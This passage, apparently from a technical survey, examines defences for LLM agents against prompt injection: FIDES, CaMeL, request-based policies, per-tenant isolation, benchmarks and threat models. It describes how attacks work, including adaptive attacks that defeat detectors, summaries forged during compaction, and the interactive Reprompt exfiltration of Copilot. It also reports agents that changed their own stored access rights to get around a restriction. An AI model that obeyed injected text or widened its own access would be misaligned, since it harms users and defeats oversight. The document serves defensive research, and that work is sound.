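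Some tasks require the first model to learn something about the email. If Alice wants a calendar event only when an email requests a meeting, the quarantined model can answer yes or no. FIDES records that the answer can take only two values, and a designer may decide that one bit from a stranger is safe enough to act on. The stranger can then influence whether the agent creates an event but cannot pass a new instruction to the model that creates it.

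FIDES does not stop an attacker from learning secrets through the choice or order of the agent's tool calls. Costa and colleagues accept this because a rule preventing it would essentially ban every outward call once the agent had read anything private.

The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker tasks in simulated workspace, travel, banking and Slack environments. With OpenAI's GPT-4o and no rules, a basic agent with one context carried out 152 injections and FIDES carried out 21. With the rules applied, the researchers counted none for either agent. The security therefore came from the rules, and the variables helped the agent complete more tasks under them.

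These zeros need two qualifications. The researchers marked a data field as untrusted whenever an attack in the benchmark used it, so no attack could arrive through a field wrongly marked as trusted. AgentDojo's own checks also counted three successful attacks against FIDES with its rules on, but the researchers discounted them after inspection. The cases they excluded included Slack messages that an injection requested but the policy allowed, because they contained no links and broke no confidentiality rule. A user might still object to receiving or sending such a message.

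The next table shows the percentage of user tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking.

| Agent | Rules | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Off | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic | On | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES | Off | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES | On | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

FIDES did better than a basic agent bound by the same rules in every area except travel. The rules rarely hindered the basic agent there because they allow many travel tools to run after the agent has read untrusted text, while GPT-4o often mishandled the variables that FIDES gave it.

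### Separating planning from reading

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, goes further by fixing the plan before any model reads untrusted text. Like FIDES, it builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to split an agent between two models. One model, the planner, turns the user's request into a program of tool calls. The other, a quarantined model, extracts the data the program needs from untrusted content and returns it in a fixed format. An interpreter runs the program, tags each value with its origin and permitted recipients, and checks each tool call against a policy before making it.

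For the example assistant, the planner might write a program that finds the latest email from a named colleague, asks the quarantined model for the proposed time and creates an event with that colleague as the guest. An injection in the email cannot add a web request or a second guest, because the program contains no such step, but it can make the quarantined model return the wrong time. If the program also took the guest's address from the email, the injection could replace the address too, unless the policy forbade it.

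Splitting the models therefore stops the attacker from adding tool calls, but the attacker can still corrupt the data in planned ones. Dongol shows how this can leak private notes. In one agent, the plan asks the quarantined model to write a reply using both Alice's notes and the attacker's email. An injection makes the model quote the notes, and the plan sends the reply to the attacker.

With tags, the interpreter marks the reply as private because the notes contributed to it, and the monitor blocks it. Dongol proves that this agent is secure however the quarantined model behaves. But the monitor also blocks replies that reveal nothing about the notes, because the tag records what the model read, not what it wrote. Even with tags, information can still leak through implicit channels in CaMeL's normal mode.

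RTBAS, another system from 2025, is designed to avoid such unnecessary refusals. According to Costa and colleagues, it estimates which parts of the context influenced a model's output, using the model's internal attention or another model as a judge. The output then inherits labels only from those parts. This should permit more calls, but a wrong estimate could remove a label the monitor needed.

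### Policies derived from the user's request

A less rigid approach keeps the ordinary agent loop but has a model write a policy from the user's request before any tool runs. In Progent, a 2025 system of this kind, the policy lists the permitted tools with limits on their arguments, and a monitor enforces it. If the user asks how much they spent in March, the policy permits reading transactions but not making payments.

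Users usually make more than one request. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) found that an agent whose policy stayed fixed after the first request completed only 12% of later tasks. The figure rose to 68% when Progent generated a new policy for each request.

The new policies created a weakness in long conversations. When the context is nearly full, the harness has a model summarise the earlier turns, a step called *compaction*. The researchers recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and OpenAI's programming agent Codex. In every one, the summary appeared as a user message, which is where Progent reads the user's request.

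In one example, a bank transaction contains an instruction to pay the attacker, and Progent blocks the payment. A summary then records the blocked payment as unfinished work. When the user makes another request, Progent reads the summary and writes a policy that permits one transfer, to the attacker's account, and the monitor correctly enforces that policy.

Well-written summaries do not solve the problem. The best summarising models usually flagged injected instructions but rarely flagged false data. In another test, the user had stated which account should receive the rent, and an attacker's notice stated a different one as fact. When the user asked the agent to pay the rent, policies based on the summary allowed the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another. Policies based on the user's own words never allowed it. Fei and colleagues prove that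 a system that sees only text cannot tell a forged record from a genuine one that looks the same.

One remedy is to give the agent and the policy writer different inputs. The agent reads the summary, while the policy writer reads the user's original messages, which the harness authenticates on arrival and copies unchanged. If a message is missing, altered or out of order, the policy permits no calls, so an attacker can stop the agent from working but cannot steer the policy. No attacker action succeeded in 40 attacked AgentDojo runs with this protection. The protection helps less when the user leaves a detail to a document, as in "pay this invoice", because the system then needs some way to authenticate the document's source.

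### Per-user isolation outside the model

An agent that serves many customers from one database can also leak one customer's data to another. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a hotel management system, where each hotel is a *tenant* with its own data. In the usual design, a tool call names a hotel and the server checks that the user may access it.

That check is enough when ordinary software makes the call, because the program's code determines which hotel's data it requests. But injected text can change which hotel an agent requests. If a manager has access to thirty hotels and is working on one, an injection can make the agent request data from any of the other twenty-nine, and the check will pass. Baig and colleagues use the term *stochastic deputy* for such an agent, which holds more authority than the request needs, chooses unpredictably how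 to use it, and receives instructions and data through the same channel.

The tool no longer takes a hotel as an argument, so the model cannot use one to request another hotel's data. Instead, the server reads the permitted hotels from the user's signed credential, and a layer below the agent filters every database query to those hotels. TrendAI recommended a similar database filter for the agent that processed passports.

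The researchers compared the designs in 373 trials with eight model configurations. In 41 trials, the model had a plausible reason to request data outside its scope. It did so 26 times, and the server with the checked argument supplied the data every time. Without the argument, the model had no tool that could make that request. But in 12 of 56 trials, the agent bypassed the restriction by changing the stored record of which hotels it could access. The scope must therefore be stored where the agent cannot change it, or carry a signature that the agent cannot forge.

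The formal guarantee is weaker than this comparison suggests, because it requires only that all the data returned belongs to hotels the user may access, and a correctly checked argument already achieves that. To protect the manager's other twenty-nine hotels, the session's credential must cover only the hotel in use. A separate advantage of the filter is that the author of a new tool cannot forget to include it.

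A data filter must cover every table in a query. In the system that Baig and colleagues examined, up to 15.72% of the rows in one relationship linked a booking at one hotel to a guest record created by another hotel. A query that filtered the bookings but not the guest records would have disclosed guests' names and contact details from one hotel to another.

The filter is also stronger when the database enforces it, because a query that bypasses the filter then produces an error. With a filter in an application module, code that connects to the database by another route can read every hotel's data. The production system used an application module because changing its main database required separate approval.

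Isolation prevents few tasks from being completed but can add considerable delay. The system opens a new database connection for each request so that one user's scope never carries over to another. Opening the connection took about 638 milliseconds, 21 times as long as a typical query, although the private network used in the measurement would have added to that time. Query time also rose from about one second to ten when a user's scope grew from 10 hotels to 15, because the database stopped using the right index. The database-enforced version did not have this slowdown.

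### Security and usefulness

The restrictions block different ways an agent can serve an attacker, so a designer may need more than one. Per-user isolation, for instance, does not stop an agent from sending the user's own data to the attacker.

| Restriction | What it removes | What the user loses | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | All use of the withdrawn tools | Tasks that need those tools after reading outside text | No untrusted text survives when the tools return |
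| Budget | Calls beyond a fixed number | Longer tasks | The plan spends the budget before reading outside text |
| Exact-call approval | Calls the user has not approved | Time and attention | The user checks the whole call |
| FIDES | Consequential calls that outside text chose, and data sent to people who may not read it | Many tasks whose steps depend on outside text | Correct labels and rules |
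| CaMeL | Calls that are not in the plan, and private data in planned calls | Tasks that nobody can plan in advance, and some harmless replies | Correct planner, tags and rules |
| Request-based policy | Calls that the request does not justify | Some later tasks | The policy writer sees only the user's words |
| Per-user isolation | Reading data outside the credential's scope | Mostly speed | The agent cannot change its scope or bypass the filter |

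Strict restrictions may leave an agent too limited to be worth using. Even a monitor that denies every call satisfies relative security, so developers also have to measure completed tasks against a fair baseline.

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent operating under the same rules. In their results, with the four environments weighted equally, the basic agent completes 84% of tasks without the rules and 42% with them, while FIDES completes 50% with them. The completion rate of FIDES is therefore about 34 percentage points lower than that of an agent with no protection.

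Even during an attack, the basic agent without rules completed an average of 72% of its user's tasks, compared with 50% for FIDES with rules. But the unprotected agent also carried out the attacker's tasks, so its higher score is a poor reason to prefer it where one wrong payment could cost more than many completed errands save.

Costa and colleagues reply that much of the loss came from the model's mistakes. GPT-4o confused variable names and made unnecessary calls that brought in untrusted data. With OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%. When the rules were off, FIDES with o1 came within 6.3% of the basic agent. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably reduce this part of the loss further.

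A better model cannot complete tasks that the rules forbid. About 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks depend on what the agent reads, compared with 5% in the workspace environment. Some banking tasks require the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also how an injection works. The researchers consider it correct to refuse these tasks. A user who wrote the file would see the refusal as a failure, and could reasonably ask for a way to mark the file as trusted.

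Completion scores can also overstate how well an agent performs. In one banking task, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions because strangers could have written them. The agent never looked at them, decided that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password. The benchmark counted this guess as a success.

Designers can allow some of the tasks that these restrictions would block by requiring user approval only for calls that could do harm. After reading mail, the example assistant could create private events without guests on its own, but ask the user to approve the exact guests, title and text of any invitation. It could then still book a meeting requested by email, and would prompt the user only before contacting someone else.

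## What a finite threat model can and cannot establish

Whether a restriction is strong enough depends on the attacker. A threat model states what the attacker can do and see, and what the designer must protect. It is always finite, but there are unlimited ways to word an injection. Researchers deal with this by listing known attacks, abilities the attacker might have, or effects the attacker might observe, and these three kinds of list support very different claims about security.

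### Known attacks

A benchmark runs an agent against a list of attacks and counts how many succeed. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark on which Costa and colleagues later tested FIDES. Its first version had 74 tools, 97 user tasks and 27 attacker tasks. Pairing each user task with every attacker task in the same environment gave 629 cases.

In each case, the benchmark gives the agent the user's task and puts the attacker's text where a stranger could have written it, such as the body of an email. A program then inspects the simulated accounts to see whether the agent did what the attacker wanted. The benchmark does not use a language model as the judge, because an injection that worked on the agent might also work on the judge.

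Debenedetti and colleagues' main attack in AgentDojo was one generic message telling the agent to do the attacker's task first. Attacks succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases against the best-performing agents, and in 8% after the researchers added a detector. They warned that it is very easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack, and they designed AgentDojo so that others could add new attacks.

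*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows how much new attacks can change the result. CAISI tested an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the strongest existing attack hijacked it in 11% of cases. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote attacks for this model using some of the tasks in the workspace environment, and tried them on others they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the accounts they are targeting.

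CAISI also found that repeated attempts raised the average success rate across five attacker tasks, from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of 25 would almost always succeed, so some cases must have been much harder than others. The average also doesn't reflect how much harm each task does. One of the five tasks was to send a harmless email, and another was to download and run a malicious program.

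Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences with *adaptive* attacks, which the attacker adjusts to the defence. Some of the defences target prompt injection. Others target jailbreaks, in which users try to get prohibited output from a model. Each attack repeated a loop: propose some texts, score how close they come to working, keep the best and use them to propose better ones. The researchers ran this loop in four ways:

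- Gradient methods calculate which changes to the text would bring the model closer to the attacker's goal.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write more successful attacks.
- A genetic search has a language model rewrite the best attacks so far.
- More than 500 people competed to write attacks by hand.

Most of the 12 defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The table shows the automated results for eight defences against prompt injection.

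| Defence | How it tries to stop an injection | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text to show the model what to trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Look for injections with a separate detector | Over 90% |
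| PIGuard | Looks for injections with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Reruns the agent with a different request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

Against AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the success rate had been as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% for Meta-SecAlign.

Attackers can adapt to a defence such as MELON, which reruns the agent with a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from that text rather than from the user, so MELON flags it. Attackers who knew this wrote injections that took effect only when the model was not summarising, so the suspicious call did not appear in the second run.

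These attackers had advantages that a criminal might lack, including large computing budgets and, when attacking detectors, access to the confidence score for each attempt. The researchers also tested different defences on different benchmarks, so the figures can't be used to rank the defences. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. But the automated attacks missed some weaknesses. In one subset of the tests, the automated search broke 69% of the scenarios, while the human participants together broke all of them.

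Newer models are harder to attack. In 2026, Hofer and colleagues adapted two automated methods to AgentDojo. The better one succeeded about 45% of the time against a small open model, Qwen3-4B. Against OpenAI's GPT-5 it succeeded about 5% of the time, or 30% when allowed four independent attempts. Injections optimised on small open models did not work on GPT-5, so an attacker who cannot practise on the target is at a disadvantage.

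People with enough attempts still find weaknesses. In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian (2026) describes a competition run by the security company Gray Swan. In it, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, trying to hijack agents without the user noticing. No model resisted every attack. According to the paper on the competition, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (2026), the researchers gave each developer the attacks on its own models. Developers can use these attacks to improve their models, but a model that then resists them would provide only weak evidence that it can resist new ones.

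A test can prove that an agent is vulnerable, because one working attack is enough, but it cannot prove that an agent is secure. Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios, but if these were independent trials, the attacks' true success rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/129), or about 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. This calculation also assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of future attacks, but attackers do not choose at random. Baig and colleagues note that, in general, passing tests limits how often a failure is likely to occur but does not make it impossible.

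### Attacker abilities

An analyst can assume that injections succeed instead of trying to predict them. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026) does this for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Its central assumption is "we grant the attacker the agent", which means that after an injection, the attacker chooses every tool call and its arguments.

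Apart from what it tells the user, an agent affects the world only through its tool calls. If no sequence of permitted calls can cause a certain harm, no injection can cause it either, including injections nobody has thought of. For instance, if an assistant can invite only 50 listed contacts, an analyst can show that it never invites anyone else without examining any injections.

Baig and colleagues use this assumption for their hotel management system. Their attacker can do four things:

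- put any text in the agent's context, and so choose every call and argument
- send requests directly to the tool server, including forged ones
- log in with a valid account that has limited access
- read everything that the server returns to the agent

The attacker cannot forge the signatures on users' credentials, get the database password, run code on the server or change its source code. The researchers see no need to measure how often injections succeed, because their guarantee is meant to hold even if every injection does.

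The guarantee then depends on the parts that the attacker doesn't control. While building the system, Baig and colleagues found that the program that reads hotel numbers from a user's credential accepted digits from any script, so group names that looked different to an administrator could refer to the same hotel. This flaw didn't involve a language model, but such a flaw can undermine the guarantee just as an injection can undermine a model's training. The 12 trials in which an agent changed its own stored access rights also succeeded outside the model.

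Narasimha trusts the operating system's kernel, the identity provider, the software that controls the cluster and the programs that enforce policy. One proposed rule stops agents from reducing a service to zero running copies. The cluster's server enforces this rule, so it applies even if an attacker steals the agent's credential and bypasses the usual route for tool calls. But the framework is a design, and Narasimha reports no measurements of how well it stops attacks or how much it slows the agent.

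Assuming that the attacker has full control of the agent also limits what a designer can prove. If the agent may send any text to any address, so can the attacker, and the designer can guarantee nothing about the agent's messages. The designer then has to narrow the permissions or protect less, as Baig and colleagues do by protecting only the hotels that the user may not access.

A narrow tool can still leak information through the attacker's choice of calls. Suppose the attacker is one of the 50 contacts whom the assistant may invite. The assistant can offer 16 time slots a day for 30 days, so each call either sends the attacker an invitation for one of 480 slots or sends them nothing. With 481 possible outcomes, each call can reveal up to log₂ 481 (about 8.9) bits of information about the user's private mail. An analyst who lists the calls will miss this leak unless the threat model also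 states what the attacker can observe.

### Observable effects

Dongol proves results about agents with a fixed plan. Each result holds under stated assumptions about what the attacker sees, how the model obeys injections and what an obeyed instruction can do. Changing any of these assumptions can reverse the result.

| Axis | Possible positions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The contents and order of messages; their timing as well; refusals and the pages the agent reads as well | Permission Probe is secure unless the attacker can see which tool the monitor refused |
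| Control of the model | One pattern of obedience; a class of patterns; every pattern in the framework | Spotlit Summariser leaks unless the model always ignores marked text |
| Injection | One tool call; a whole program; a false answer from a quarantined model | Poisoned Variable leaks if an injected program's changes persist, but not if a sandbox discards them |

Spotlit Summariser is Alice's email summariser with Spotlighting added. Dongol proves that marking text cannot protect the summariser against a worst-case model, because for any way a model might respond to plain text, another model responds to the marked text in the same way. The proof does not establish how real models behave, but the adaptive attacks on Spotlighting in AgentDojo suggest that the worst case is realistic.

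An analyst who assumes the attacker who sees the most can still miss a leak, because Dongol's analysis with timing compares only runs that take the same number of steps. Suppose a secret is either 0 or 1, the agent takes an extra internal step if it is 1, and an injection sends the secret to the attacker. The analysis with timing reports no leak because it never compares the two runs, while the simpler analysis finds the leak. The analyst may therefore need both analyses.

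The fence theorem's condition on when the model obeys applies throughout the framework, so a refusal cannot affect when later injected calls occur. Real agents often see refusals in their context and may try something else. Dongol leaves models that adapt in this way to future work.

The proofs apply to a real agent only if its deployment meets seven assumptions.

| Assumption | What must be true | How it might fail |
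|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution | A trusted program runs the plan, and the model cannot change its steps | The model makes the plan as it goes |
| Complete mediation | Every call and untrusted read goes through the monitor, one at a time | The agent has a browser that the monitor does not control |
| Mediated reads | Outside text enters the context only after the monitor allows it | The harness adds new emails to the context automatically |
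| Silent denials | Refusals have no effect that the attacker can see | A public log records them |
| Limited observation | The attacker cannot see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps | The agent's reply loads an image from the attacker's server |
| Fresh sessions | A new session clears everything the model kept from outside text | The agent's memory keeps an injected instruction |
| Trusted channels | The attacker cannot write to sources that the plan trusts | The user's calendar accepts outsiders' invitations |

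A harness can meet some of these by design. For example, AgentDojo's harness checks and carries out every call itself, which gives it complete mediation and mediated reads.

Besides hijacking and agents that choose their own calls, Dongol excludes multi-agent systems, mistakes by the planner, probabilities, and side channels such as patterns in encrypted traffic. The attack on ServiceNow's cooperating agents is therefore out of scope. Tools whose replies depend on the call, such as search engines, are also out of scope.

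Some real attacks fit the framework after simplification. In an attack on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, a stranger's report on a public project made an agent publish data from the user's private projects. Dongol reproduces this leak and proves that a fence stops it. In the reported attack, the injection first made the agent fetch the private data. The model omits this step because its calls return no data, so the agent holds the private data from the start. This simplification matters more when the attacker can read one answer before asking the next question.

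### Attackers who reply

Varonis' *Reprompt* describes an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant. The Hacker News explains how it worked:

1. The user clicks a link to Microsoft's own website that contains an injected prompt, and Copilot treats the prompt as the user's request.
2. Copilot contacts the attacker's server. The prompt tells it to repeat each action, because Microsoft's protection against leaks checked only the first request.
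3. The server replies with a new instruction. Copilot follows it and sends back the answer.
4. The server uses that answer to choose the next instruction.

If an answer revealed the victim's industry, for example, the server could ask for details that are sensitive in that industry. Varonis found that these requests could continue after the user closed the chat. Inspecting the first prompt would not reveal what the attacker would ask for later. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, which did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for businesses.

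Replies make an attack shorter and harder to recognise. Suppose an attacker has five questions for each of 20 industries. An injection written in advance would have to contain all 100 questions and explain when to use them. If the attacker already knows the victim's industry, the server needs to send only five.

Dongol's analysis compares two runs only when both receive the same input. A server like the one in Reprompt sends different text once the answers differ, so the analysis would not compare those runs. By assuming a server with fixed replies, it could still detect that the first answer leaks, but it could not detect what the attacker gains from choosing later questions. That gain matters most for agents designed to answer strangers, because each permitted answer can help the attacker choose the next question.

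A fence might have interrupted Reprompt by withdrawing web access when the first reply arrived. But Dongol's proof would not apply, even if it did not exclude interactive tools, because the injected prompt arrived as the user's own request, so a trusted planner would have turned the attacker's task into the plan.

The full-control assumption covers an attacker who replies, because Baig and colleagues require their goal to hold for every sequence of calls an attacker could choose, including those where the attacker sees each result before choosing the next call. In return, the goal protects less. A conversation like the one in Reprompt could not reach another customer's hotels, but it could extract data that the user is allowed to see.

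### Why no program can check every system

Even with a precise threat model, an analyst may have no reliable way to compute whether a system is secure. Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman proved this for access control in 1976.

In their model, a table lists the rights that each *subject*, such as a user or program, has over each *object*, such as a file. Subjects can also be objects. A fixed set of commands changes the table. Each command checks for certain rights and, if they are present, adds or removes rights, or creates or deletes subjects and objects. For example, a command might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it. The *safety question* is whether any sequence of commands can add a particular right to a cell of the table that didn't contain it.

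Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system. They showed that an access-control system can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape:

1. Each square of the tape that the machine has used becomes a subject.
2. A right that the subject has over itself represents the symbol in that square. Another right marks the machine's position and its current state.
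3. Each subject has a right over the next one, which keeps the squares in order.
4. Each rule of the machine becomes a command that checks the current state and symbol and makes the change the rule requires. If the machine needs another square, a command creates a new subject.

The right that represents the machine's final state appears in the table only if the machine stops. An algorithm that answered the safety question would therefore determine whether any given Turing machine stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

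The proof requires a system that can keep creating subjects and make several changes in one command. Under tighter rules, a program can always find the answer. A system with four subjects, ten objects (including those subjects) and three kinds of right has a table with 4 × 10 × 3 = 120 entries, each of which is present or absent.

- *If no command creates anything*, there are at most 2¹²⁰ possible tables, or about 1.3 × 10³⁶. A program could check them all in principle, though not in practice.
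- *If each command makes only one change*, the program needs to consider only short sequences. Removing rights never helps, because commands check only for rights that are present, and one new subject is enough. The shortest leak then has at most 3 × 5 × 11 + 1 = 166 commands. But this rule is too strict for most systems, since one command could not both create a file and make someone its owner.
- *If commands only add rights*, without creating or removing anything, the program can apply every available command until nothing changes. This takes at most 120 additions.

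The last case resembles tracing paths from private data to a sink, where adding a tool can create a path but never remove one. An agent with fixed tools and accounts may be simple enough for this kind of check. An agent that can install skills, connect to new servers and create accounts is closer to the general problem.

The 1976 result concerns rights, so a system that passes the check may still reveal information through an implicit channel. The result also doesn't rule out proving that a particular system is safe, as Lowe did for the corrected Needham-Schroeder protocol. Dongol's fence theorem covers every fixed plan under its assumptions, and applying it doesn't require working out what each plan computes. Sufficient conditions of this kind can reject some harmless agents, but a designer can check them.

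### What to include in a threat model

A useful threat model is specific enough for someone to find a case that contradicts it. Suppose the designer of the example assistant wants to keep the user's mail and files private. The designer might write:

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| What the attacker can do | Send mail, share files, publish web pages, and make the agent attempt any tool call, including after seeing an earlier result |
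| What the attacker can observe | Invitations they receive, requests to their websites, and the timing of both |
| What the designer must protect | Everything in the user's mail and files, except what the user approves for an invitation |
| What the designer trusts | The monitor, the calendar service and the user's check of each invitation |
| What the threat model leaves out | False answers to the user, and attackers who have the user's password |
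| Which system it describes | The current four tools, accounts and settings |

This already rules out letting the assistant fetch outside pages while private mail is in its context, because its choice of page is an implicit channel. Asking the user to approve invitations does not close that channel.

The threat model also helps the designer respond to a new attack. If the attack uses only the listed abilities and observations, there is a mistake in the restrictions or in the argument for them. If it breaks an assumption, as SpAIware did by carrying an instruction into a new session, the designer can repair the deployment or stop relying on that assumption. If the threat model doesn't cover the attack, the designer has to decide whether to extend it. For example, if a threat model had considered only fixed emails and pages, Reprompt would be a reason to add attackers who reply to the agent.

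Known attacks remain useful for checking the trusted parts. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers full details of a defence so they can look for its weakest point. For the example assistant, those testers should try to reach a tool without going through the monitor, or to get the user to approve an invitation with something harmful in a part the approval screen does not show.
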